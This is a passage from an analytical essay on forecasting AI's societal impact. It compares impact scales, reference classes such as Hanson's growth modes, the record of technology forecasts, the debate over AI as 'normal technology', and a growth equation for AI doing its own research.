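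We can trust the order of the levels more than the distances between them. Few people would dispute that agriculture outranks the credit card. The scale also helps establish whether someone who calls AI "huge" means as big as social media or as big as the Industrial Revolution.

### One number for different kinds of significance

The printing press and nuclear weapons both score 9, for nearly opposite reasons. The press deeply changed religion, science and government over several centuries, while nuclear weapons score so high because of the small chance that they will cause an extreme catastrophe. A government that knew only a new technology's score wouldn't know whether to invest in education or in protection against disaster.

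Silver also mixes realised and expected impact, judging electricity by what it has done and nuclear weapons by what they might do. If he judged every technology by what it might do, some others would probably move up, such as biotechnology, which could help someone create a pandemic. If he counted only impact so far, nuclear weapons would fall, perhaps to 8, since they have reshaped relations between states but killed far fewer people than ordinary weapons.

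The panel's question has the same ambiguity. Suppose that by 2040 AI has raised output a little and has given several governments the means to destroy civilisation, which none has used. A panellist who follows Silver's reasoning about nuclear weapons would rate AI a 9, while one who counts only what has happened might rate it a 7. The question is about the impact AI will have achieved, which favours the 7, but it includes no example that would settle the matter. Anyone who chose 9 because a catastrophe might happen by 2040, and also put some probability on 10 for the same catastrophe, would be counting it twice.

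The word "net" is another difficulty, because it could be read to mean that large benefits and large harms cancel out. Most panellists probably took it to mean "overall", since the levels run from small to large, not from bad to good. Silver's chart deals with this better, because it divides each level into good and bad outcomes.

The Forecasting Research Institute's later surveys ask about harms and benefits separately. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers longer lives, fewer deaths from disease and greater wealth. These questions are much more useful for planning than a level on the scale, because a government can act on a specific problem, such as a pandemic or a shortage of doctors, but can't tell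 from a rating of 9 which problems to address.

### How wording changes the answers

Small differences in wording can greatly change forecasts of extreme events. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, cites a 2023 survey by the same institute about human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing the odds of events such as being struck by lightning. In a survey by the research group AI Impacts, replacing "tasks" with "occupations" moved the median date for AI outperforming people by 69 years.

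Connacher Murphy, one of the panel's researchers, replied to Bouchard that the extinction result mostly reflects the difficulty of measuring very low probabilities. He also thought it reasonable to give different dates for tasks and occupations. He agreed that framing matters and said the panel was running its own tests of it. Both objections are fair, but the difficulty with low probabilities could still affect the panel's figure for level 10. If asking the question differently reduced that figure from 11% to 1%, the expected impact would fall from 13.75 units to 3.75.

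Bouchard mainly objects to a different question, which offered three scenarios for AI in 2030. Even the slowest included robots that could load a dishwasher, so the question may have led people to expect too much progress. This objection applies less to the question about Silver's scale, because its lowest option is a brand of windscreen wipers.

But a list of options can also influence the answers, because people who have to divide 100% among several options tend to drift towards equal shares. A panellist with no opinion might give each of the six levels about 17%, which implies a 33% chance of level 9 or above and an expected impact of 18.5 units, more than the experts' total. The experts clearly did more than divide the probability evenly, since they put twice as much on level 8 as an even split would. Still, their 35% for levels 9 and 10 together is so close to the even split's 33% that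 it is weak evidence of any special knowledge about the most extreme outcomes. Asking the question with levels 9 and 10 combined, or with level 7 divided in two, would help to show how much the list affects the answers.

### Grades instead of numbers

Some researchers use broad categories and make no claim about ratios. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI with effects at least as significant as those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under one of his more concrete definitions, AI would qualify if it could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, unaided and at a similar cost to human workers.

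This concrete version is easier to check, but it describes what AI can do, and a capability can exist for years before it changes society. The general definition avoids that problem, but people will disagree about what is "comparable" to the Industrial Revolution, and they may not be able to settle it until long after the change has happened.

Karnofsky's threshold corresponds roughly to level 9 on Silver's scale, so the experts' forecasts imply about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2040. If each level represents ten times the impact of the one below, levels 9 and 10 account for 97% of the expected impact. The threshold therefore works well for identifying the outcomes that matter most, but it groups a second Industrial Revolution with human extinction.

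Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone proposed three grades in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2022):

1. Narrowly transformative AI causes practically irreversible change in one area of society, such as warfare or education.
2. Transformative AI causes practically irreversible change in most important aspects of life.
3. Radically transformative AI causes change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

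Unlike Silver's scale, these grades explicitly account for breadth and permanence. The copier would probably get no grade, since digital documents have replaced much of what it did, although its effect on copyright law has lasted. Electricity would be transformative and nuclear weapons only narrowly transformative, because the weapons have mainly changed war and diplomacy, whereas Silver ranks nuclear weapons above electricity. The grades better describe what nuclear weapons have changed so far, but a safety agency that relied on them could easily overlook the danger of a nuclear war.

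The two schemes also define "transformative AI" differently. AI that changed society as much as electricity did would count as transformative for Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, but not for Karnofsky, whose threshold is closer to their highest grade. If level 8 roughly matches the middle grade in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scheme, the panel's experts give transformative AI a 70% chance by 2040 under that scheme's definition and a 35% chance under Karnofsky's.

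## Choosing a reference class

An expert who gives transformative AI a 35% chance of arriving by 2040 needs a basis for that estimate. The usual advice to forecasters is to start from the base rate in a class of similar past cases.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the business scholar Dan Lovallo described the best-known example in 1993. Kahneman had joined a team writing a school curriculum on decision-making, and its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum specialist how similar teams had done. The specialist, who had just given an optimistic estimate himself, recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. The team took eight years. Kahneman and Lovallo called forecasting from a project's own details the "inside view" and forecasting from the record of similar projects the "outside view".

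Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, turned the outside view into a procedure. A planner picks a class of past projects, finds the spread of their results and adjusts the new estimate to match. In 258 transport projects, he and his colleagues found that railways had cost an average of 45% more than planned and roads 20% more. Under guidance he helped write for the British government in 2004, planners who want only a 20% risk of an overrun should add 57% to a railway's estimated cost.

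This works for railways because there are dozens of them and they are fairly similar. For AI, people can't agree on which cases to count.

### One case, many classes

The nineteenth-century logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. An Englishman with tuberculosis belongs to both classes, so whether he should move there depends on which class we use. Records of Englishmen with tuberculosis would help, but his age, diet and family history may matter too. Each added detail leaves fewer cases to compare, until the only one left is his own. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

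The table shows the problem for AI. A "momentous" effect here means one at least as large as that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The rates are rough judgements.

| Class that AI might belong to | Past cases | How often the effect was momentous |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily promoted inventions | Hundreds, from airships to virtual reality | Under 1% |
| General-purpose technologies | 24 on the best-known list | About 17% |
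| Changes in the world economy's growth rate | 2 since about 5000 BC | 100%, but with only about a 1% chance of one in any thirty years |
| New species more capable than the existing ones | 1, our own | 100% |

The 17% figure comes from counting four of the 24 general-purpose technologies: the domestication of plants, the domestication of animals, the steam engine and the factory system. Someone who also counts writing, printing, iron and electricity gets 33%.

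The last row is the most alarming. Neanderthals and several other human species were alive 100,000 years ago, and none is left. But a biologist could put AI in the wider class of species that arrive somewhere new. By a common rule of thumb, about one in ten of these species becomes established, and one in ten of those becomes a pest, so about 1% of arrivals become pests. The wider class has far more cases, but very few of the arriving species were smarter than everything already living there.

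### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson has worked out the third row in the most detail. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) uses estimates of world output going back two million years. For most of that time nearly everyone lived close to subsistence, so the early figures are based on population estimates. Hanson found that three periods of exponential growth, which he calls modes, fit the series well.

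| Mode | Time for output to double | Became dominant | Doublings of output during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | More than 9.2 |

Output doubled about 246 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 144 times as fast under industry as under farming. Under industry, it doubles every 6.3 years. If a new mode were faster than industry by a similar factor, output would double every 1.3 weeks (6.3 years ÷ 246) to 2.3 weeks (6.3 years ÷ 144).

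This class gives very different chances depending on how one measures time. There have been two transitions in about 7,000 years, so the chance of one in the next thirty years is a little under 1%. But Hanson prefers to count doublings of output, on the theory that new modes become possible when the economy is large enough. The industrial mode has already lasted for more doublings than hunting or farming did, so a new mode looks overdue. He found that it should have arrived in 1976 or 1996 by this measure. A variant of the calculation gives 2067 or 2075.

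Hanson also tested his models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and checking their predictions for the next hundred years. Output grew 37-fold over that period. A four-mode version predicted 35-fold growth, but the three-mode version he prefers predicted only 22-fold.

Growth since then has been slower than the preferred version predicts. That version puts the midpoint of the change from farming to industry in 2020, when growth should have been halfway between the two modes' rates, or about 5.5% a year. The world economy has actually been growing at 3% to 3.5%.

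His estimate has also changed a lot. In a June 1998 message called *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he expected the next doubling time to be between one month and four years. In the December 2000 version of the paper, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. "Weakly" seems right because the pattern has so few transitions.

Others see continuous acceleration in much the same data, with no separate modes. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The first took 1,000 years, the next two took 600 and 200, and the one that ended in 1975 took 15. But the doubling after that took 20 years and the current one is taking longer still, so a forecaster who looks only at the last fifty years would predict a slowdown. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear which period deserves more weight.

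In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky grants that there is no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a regular pattern. He argues that this matters little for his purposes, because under either reading growth has sped up enormously before and could do so again this century. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* set off a long argument about the evidence. One participant, who had built a growth model himself, commented that the data are so bad that advanced mathematics may offer no more insight than ordinary debate.

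Economic growth has changed dramatically over the long run of history, which is good evidence against the claim that it can't. But this history is very little help in predicting when the next change will come or whether AI will cause it.

### The dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Hanson has argued about this for two decades with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who expects advanced AI to be extremely dangerous. In a 2005 email exchange, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky wrote that there is no outside view of when AI will arrive. He thought an outside view was for cases where one can look up what happened the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing.

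Hanson replied that forecasters can make do with much less. They could collect all predictions of events said to be unprecedented and count how many came true. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson already had a good idea of the result when he chose that class, and asked why he shouldn't instead use predictions by people whose names end in N. Hanson answered that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement, just as simple statistical formulas often beat expert judgement.

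Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), after a commenter had classed belief in a coming AI revolution among "beliefs in coming of a new world", with an alleged success rate of 0%. Hanson used his growth modes as the reference class. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose, he would compare self-improving AI with the origin of life and the beginning of human design. He would then conclude that anyone who expects things to go on roughly as before will look "pathetically overconservative". He called this trading of rival classes "reference class tennis" and said he would rather not play it.

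Yudkowsky also asked which cases the evidence for the outside view covers. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it. When researchers asked about earlier essays, the students said they had usually finished one day before. Yudkowsky accepts the outside view here because each new essay is much like the earlier ones. Farming and self-improving AI are not obviously the same kind of thing, so the method's success with essays doesn't show that it works for AI.

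Hanson protested that he had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length and had never tried to end the discussion. He sees outside and inside views as ends of a continuum. Outside views rely on surface features whose usefulness is well known, while inside views rely on ideas about internal workings and on longer chains of inference. He thinks Yudkowsky's concepts of "intelligence" and "self-improvement" need a track record before anyone depends heavily on them.

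Yudkowsky is right that the experiments on essays and curricula don't justify a confident forecast from three growth modes. But his alternative, reasoning from causes, produces what he calls "weak, vague predictions", so it can't give a percentage either. Hanson has at least said what evidence would move him, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*: examples of single large innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, and concrete outside-view models that predict AI soon.

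### Two labels that hide the choice

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks people should stop saying "outside view". In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), he lists things he has heard people call by that name, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods and feeling that an idea sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of AI timelines appears on both this list and his list for "inside view". He guesses that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involve a reference class, and the others get scientific credibility they don't deserve. He wants people to name the method they are using instead. An analogy, for example, is like a reference class with lower standards, because it can involve few cases and looser similarities.

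One reviewer of the post objected that people also misuse the word "truth", yet nobody proposes to drop it. Another reader still finds the two terms helpful for distinguishing arguments based on patterns from those based on mechanisms. Kokotajlo called a milder version of his advice (say which kind of outside view you mean) very sensible, though he stood by the stronger one. The milder version seems enough, because critics can check a claim such as "four of 24 general-purpose technologies" whatever the forecaster calls her method.

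"Technology" is a similarly vague label. Some optimists argue that people have feared new technology for centuries and have nearly always been wrong. Opponents call this the "technology bucket error", because it groups together ploughs, glucose monitors, computer viruses and chemical weapons, which share almost nothing that affects whether they do good. AI is a technology, but people could also describe it as a weapon or an alien mind, and those descriptions would support different forecasts.

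Defenders of the broad class reply that "technology is good", like "lying is bad", has exceptions but is usually right, and that overriding it takes strong evidence. They also argue that the estimate should be more reliable because a broad class has more cases. But extra cases help only if they are alike in the relevant way, and we can learn very little about the risk of a space flight from records of a million car journeys.

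The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. If AI has a 90% chance of being wonderful and a 10% chance of being catastrophic, it fits the rule that technology usually turns out well, but it is still far more dangerous than anything a government would normally allow.

### A forecast from three classes

A forecaster who can't decide between reference classes can average their forecasts, weighting each class by her probability that it is the best guide to AI. The numbers below are invented. The outcome is that AI has a momentous effect within thirty years, and the observation is that by 2030 AI systems do most AI research with little human help.

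| Class | Starting weight | Chance of a momentous effect | Chance of the observation | New weight after the observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily promoted inventions | 30% | 1% | 5% | 7% |
| General-purpose technologies | 60% | 15% | 20% | 56% |
| Changes in growth rate | 10% | 80% | 80% | 37% |

Her starting forecast is (0.30 × 0.01) + (0.60 × 0.15) + (0.10 × 0.80) = 0.173, or about 17%. Nearly half of it comes from the class she weights at only 10%.

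Bayes' theorem tells her how to change the weights if she sees AI systems doing most AI research. She multiplies each starting weight by the chance that the class gave to the observation:

1. Promoted inventions: 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015
2. General-purpose technologies: 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12
3. Changes in growth rate: 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08

These add up to 0.215. Dividing each by that total gives the new weights, which raise the forecast from 17% to 38%. If people still do most AI research in 2030, the same calculation instead lowers the forecast to about 12%.

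A second forecaster could start with the same weights and the same 17% but think AI would probably do its own research even if it were an ordinary general-purpose technology. If he puts that chance at 60% instead of 20%, the observation raises his forecast only to 26%. Both forecasters have followed the rule correctly, so people who disagree about AI can watch the same events and still disagree afterwards, unless they say in advance how likely those events would be under each class.

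For simplicity, the example treats the classes as mutually exclusive, although the steam engine belongs to both the second and the third. It also assumes that the observation changes only the weights. But if AI did its own research, a momentous effect would probably become more likely within the second class too, so the forecast should rise above 38%.

### How past cases mislead

These calculations are only as good as the record behind them, and hindsight can distort how we read that record. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimate how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who were told that one of the outcomes had happened rated it as more likely than people who were told no outcome. Similarly, someone who knows that electricity transformed industry will find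 it hard to imagine how uncertain this looked in 1885, and will judge AI's prospects against a past that seems more predictable than it was.

People also forget technologies that failed, such as the atmospheric railways of the 1840s, which used air pressure to push trains, and the Picturephone, the video telephone that AT&T began selling in 1970. If there were nine equally promising failures for each of the 24 general-purpose technologies, the four momentous ones would be four out of 240, and the rate would fall from 17% to under 2%. Nobody has a complete list of failures, so nobody knows the correct rate.

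Selection can also hide the worst outcomes. If a new technology had wiped out humanity, no one would be left to record it, so the absence of such a case from history is less reassuring than it seems.

The reference classes also differ in size. A standard formula from Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates a rate as (successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2), assuming that every possible rate was equally plausible beforehand. The class of new species more capable than the existing ones has one case and one success, so the estimate is 2 ÷ 3, or 67%. The 95% range around that estimate runs from 16% to 99%, so the single case rules out very little. If none of fifty promoted inventions had a momentous effect, the estimate would be 1 ÷ 52, or about 2%, with a much narrower range.

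Small samples make it easier to choose a class because it gives the answer one wants. Yudkowsky's point about names that end in N also applies to his own choice of the origin of life, which is the comparison one would expect from somebody who already thought that AI would change everything. A forecaster can limit this bias by publishing the forecast from every class she considered.

### The record of technology forecasts

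Forecasts about technology are a reference class too. The marketing scholar Steven Schnaars reviewed hundreds of predictions from the 1970s in books, magazines and industry reports. He concluded that about 80% were wrong, and that experts did no better than non-experts. Most of the wrong predictions overestimated how soon people would want a new product, unlike the forecast that the office copier would hardly sell.

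Later studies give a more favorable picture of forecasting. In 2002 Richard Albright checked a list of 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had judged in 1967 very likely to appear before 2000. Fewer than half had appeared in time, but in computing and communications about 80% had. Shannon Fye and colleagues (2013) found that quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts more accurate than long-range ones. The forecasts they collected were about as likely to place an event too late as too early.

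These scores depend on how strictly the judge reads vague predictions, so the gap between 20% and 80% doesn't mean much. The scores do suggest we should heavily discount specific claims about products and dates. They are much weaker evidence about whether AI as a whole will matter, because most of the predictions were narrower.

Some AI forecasts have been too early and others too late. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and reported in 2012 that over a third placed it roughly 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of when the prediction was made. Several of those dates had already passed. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters said 2.3% and AI experts 8.6%, but systems from OpenAI and Google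 DeepMind both did it in July 2025. Discounting every AI forecast because the early ones were too optimistic would have made these estimates less accurate.

### How often progress jumps

AI Impacts studied another kind of base rate, the frequency of sudden jumps. Its researchers, led by Katja Grace, examined nearly forty long-running trends, such as the size of ships and the power of explosives, and looked for single steps that equalled many years of progress at the earlier pace. By 2020 they had found ten events that clearly amounted to more than a century of progress in at least one trend, and 53 smaller or less certain jumps. The first nuclear weapons advanced explosive power by about as much as 7,000 years of progress at the earlier pace.

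About a third of the trends contained a large jump. Many of the records cover centuries, however, and the average was about one large jump per trend every thousand years, or a 3% chance in any thirty years. Even that rate is probably too high for a typical technology, because the researchers chose trends in which people suspected a jump.

A jump in one measurement also may not matter much. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, is among the ten because it was much larger than any earlier ship, but it lost money carrying passengers. Electricity, by contrast, had large effects without any single dramatic step. The study is useful for judging whether AI's abilities will leap ahead without warning, which seems unlikely but not absurd on this record alone. It is little help in judging how much society would change as a result.

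### The claim that no precedent applies

Some people would reject all of these classes. The historian Adam Tooze argues in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, published on 3 October 2026, that historical analogies mostly console us. Uncertain people turn to history and find a story whose ending they already know, such as the defeat of fascism or the superpowers' management of the nuclear arms race. He observes that we talk more about the Manhattan Project than about Hiroshima. He made a related complaint in *Chartbook 451 What times are these?* about a Berlin panel on crisis whose sensible members began from old promises such as municipal socialism.

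Tooze's main argument that AI is not another Manhattan Project is economic. He attributes today's dangerous technologies to "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering", and repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the bomb project would not have caused a stock-market crash. Stopping the AI boom might well cause one, so companies and governments have a much stronger motive to continue than officials had in the 1940s.

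The charge that people compare AI with nuclear weapons for consolation fits some uses of nuclear history. Hendrycks and his co-authors, for instance, begin with the danger of catastrophe and end with a form of deterrence modelled on nuclear deterrence, which held. But the charge doesn't fit the researchers and executives who listed AI alongside nuclear war in their 2023 statement on extinction, since they wanted to alarm people. Whether a comparison comforts us is also a poor test of its accuracy.

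Tooze's own essay shows how hard it is to avoid comparisons. He found the economic difference by comparing AI with the Manhattan Project. When he describes the present in his own terms, he asks readers to imagine *Dr Strangelove* combined with the financier Gordon Gekko from *Wall Street* and a little of *The Big Short*, a film about the 2008 financial crisis. He is still comparing the present with a nuclear standoff and a credit bubble, and credit bubbles are a fairly well-documented reference class.

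People who refuse every explicit comparison usually keep an implicit one. Kokotajlo points out that intuition is often unconscious pattern-matching, and the economic historian Brad DeLong (2026), in *Social Theory for the Mid-21st Century*, thinks we use analogies because building a model from scratch takes much more mental effort. Krugman admits that it is odd to look to history for guidance on something that by definition has never happened, but does it anyway. A reader of Tooze's essay answered that what is happening may be new, but we can still explain it by working up from the details. That is a good way to find out what is changing, but estimating how large the change will be still requires numbers from somewhere. Someone who calls AI too new to compare with anything, and then plans for 2% growth and a normal pension, has used the last fifty years as the reference class without checking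 whether AI belongs in it.

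## Will AI follow the pattern of earlier technologies?

Narayanan and Kapoor have made the best-known case that AI resembles earlier technologies. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI's large effects will take decades, as electricity's did. Critics replied that AI will soon do things no earlier technology could, and some of these critics later joined Narayanan and Kapoor in a statement of what they all accept.

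### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to describe today's AI, predict its foreseeable future, and recommend how to treat it. They think people can and should treat AI as a tool, and can keep control of it without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs. They don't mean that AI will be dull or predictable. In September 2025, they wrote in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title, except that it would not have signalled their disagreement with people who treat AI as an exception.

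A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, cites an interview in which Narayanan describes a future where chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to AI systems. "Normal" is an odd word for that future, but the prediction depends much less on the word than on the separate timescales for inventing methods, building products and adopting them. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish the decision to adopt a product from the slower changes in organisations, laws and habits that follow.

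As a hypothetical example, suppose a better model takes one year to develop, a product based on it takes four more, and firms need another ten to reorganise around the product. The whole process takes 15 years. If faster AI research cut the model's development time to zero, the process would still take 14 years.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks AI would shorten the later stages too. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), he predicts that within two to ten years AI will enter recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI and the improved systems make further improvements faster. The resulting models would be so capable that any list of things AI can't do would be worthless.

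Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie mostly outside the technology, so a better design can't remove them. They added in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improvement happens. Both positions are too general, because AI can reduce some delays more than others. A better model can't do much to shorten a clinical trial, whose length depends on how fast a disease progresses, but AI can already help the programmers who largely determine how long it takes to connect a model to a firm's accounts.

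### From a model to a useful product

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and within hours was better than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. That took more than twenty years, because a mistake on the road can kill someone and companies could expand each round of testing only a little. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similarly slow progress wherever errors have serious consequences. Much of what organisations know is also unwritten, so an AI system may have to learn it separately in each industry or even each firm. Narayanan told a World Bank conference that learning from the internet is over and that AI now has to learn by doing.

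They also warn against reading too much into exam results, because the work that is easiest to measure is often the least important part of a profession. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, which rewards the recall of legal facts. Preparing a court filing is much harder to test because it takes judgement and good lawyers disagree about how to do it.

Alexander replied that a teenager learns to drive in hours. If people can learn from so little data, the twenty years reflect a weakness of present methods. One reader objected that people may be born with much of the necessary wiring, since people learning to ride a motorcycle steer correctly without anyone explaining how. The AI Futures Project answered that a learner draws on hundreds of earlier skills, and that a sufficiently data-efficient AI system could do the same.

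If someone builds an AI system that learns a new job as fast as a person does, the history of self-driving cars will no longer be much of a guide. But nobody knows how close such a system is, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a single breakthrough would work for every kind of task.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts that benchmarks can mislead and that institutions change slowly, but argues that some of the essay's examples are out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that a social media feed needs up to a million lines of ordinary code around its AI model. According to the critique, AI was writing much of this kind of code a year later, including about 90% of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

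AI has sped up coding, as the critique says, but the output of finished software hasn't risen to match. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 on a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Some other step, such as testing or finding customers, seems to have become the bottleneck, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

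### Access and use

About 40% of American adults adopted generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for personal computers within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor think this comparison overstates how fast AI has spread, because computers were expensive and the figures ignore how many hours people use each technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology* instead compares AI with search engines, social media and smartphones, which spread over years rather than decades. Alexander adds that many professionals already use AI at work, whatever their institutions have formally decided.

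Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their newsletter that access to a technology isn't the same as diffusion. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on a given day. A majority of American doctors said they used AI, but that included using it to transcribe dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for help with a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months and then apparently needed another year to reach 200 million.

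These figures are between one and three years old, so doctors may use AI differently today. They still show how a count of users can mislead, much as the number of copiers in offices did.

Narayanan and Kapoor once dismissed the feeling that AI is arriving unusually fast as a bias, but they now think there is a good reason for it. Home internet access spread gradually as computers got cheaper and connections improved, and people learned along the way. New AI features reach everyone on the same day, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them, even if they mostly decide not to.

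As with electricity, slow diffusion mainly affects the timing of AI's effects rather than their eventual size. It is therefore good evidence against a transformed economy in 2030, but very weak evidence about the economy in 2075.

Slow adoption also limits how widely AI's effects spread much more than it limits the risk of rare, extreme harm. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepts that the economy looks normal so far but worries about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed in their newsletter that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Their reasons for reassurance about misuse are instead that defenders can use AI too and that society can strengthen its defences. For instance, they would fight fraudulent emails with better filters and safer browsers, because the model that writes such an email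 can't distinguish it from honest marketing.

For accidents, they would compare AI with nuclear power instead of nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because a country that builds unsafe reactors mostly harms itself. The comparison seems right for a badly designed medical chatbot, but it doesn't cover an AI system that attacks computers abroad. They also leave military AI out of their analysis.

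### Limits on research and on skill

Progress in AI methods may also be limited. The number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that progress has kept up, because researchers concentrate on popular ideas. The field neglected neural networks for decades and has relied on one design, the transformer, for most of the last ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas have more difficulty gaining recognition in fields that publish more papers.

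The AI Futures Project instead measures results, and says that AI efficiency doubles about every year with the same amount of computing power. A technology can improve while keeping a basic design feature, as transport did between oxcarts and bullet trains, which both have round wheels. This is a good answer to the claim that AI has stagnated, though a field can improve quickly with one approach and still miss a better one.

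The two sides disagree more deeply about how far AI can surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor think power over the environment matters most, and that humans get it mostly from their tools, of which AI is one more. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who are using AI. They think few important tasks are like chess, where a human partner adds almost nothing. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than teams of trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, two areas where they believe trained people are already close to the limit.

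Alexander replied that there is no reason to expect evolution on the African savanna to have produced the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that they had never claimed a biological limit, because training and tools improve human forecasters too. Chess is still a difficult precedent for their view. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says that Garry Kasparov promoted teams of humans and computers after losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, and that by about 2013 the human partner had become useless.

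The evidence so far is moving against the two predictions but has not refuted them. According to Forecasting Research Institute figures cited in the critique, language models forecast better than the median member of the public but remain about 20% behind superforecasters, whom they would match by mid-2027 if the trend continues. Matching them would not be "meaningfully outperforming" them, especially since teams do better than individuals. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. But people often give to charity willingly, an objection Narayanan and Kapoor had already made to an earlier test that asked people to give up a £20 bonus.

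### What the two sides agree on

In November 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan, who wrote the essay, and three of the people who wrote *AI 2027* published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a statement drafted by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. They agree that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, which they define as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. They also agree that the result would not be normal at all if companies built and deployed strong AGI within a decade.

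The dispute is mostly about whether strong AGI is coming soon. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can produce it in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from events in the real world, at the speed they happen. *AI 2027* forecasts that AI will automate AI research first and that the rest will follow quickly. Its authors' median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

According to the Asterisk statement, neither side would be surprised if AI beat human experts on every major benchmark by 2027 or 2028 but still sometimes failed, at the end of 2029, to book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. All the authors expect early 2029 to look much like 2025, with people doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently. They also agree that nobody has solved the problem of making AI systems behave as intended, and that AI should not control critical systems.

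The expectation about science already looks doubtful. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with computer-checkable proofs. The company says the unchecked results could contain errors, but this is still far more original mathematics than the statement would lead one to expect by 2026. However, the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe hardly apply to mathematics, because it needs no laboratory or patients.

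### When AI does the research

Earlier general-purpose technologies helped researchers, but people still had to do the research. If AI can do it instead, progress might speed itself up. AI research is the most important case, and a simple equation from growth economics shows what would have to be true for this to happen there.

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it does on a given number of chips. Let R be the amount of research effort. Then:

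growth rate of A = c × R^λ ÷ A^β

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much faster progress becomes with more effort, and it is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as the easy ideas run out. While people do the research, R can grow only as fast as companies hire, and rising difficulty slows progress.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If its efficiency doubles, research effort doubles too, so A can take the place of R:

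growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Progress accelerates by itself if λ is greater than β, meaning that each improvement adds more to research effort than to the difficulty of the next improvement. The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months.

| Value of β | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (accelerates) | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |
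| 1 (steady) | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
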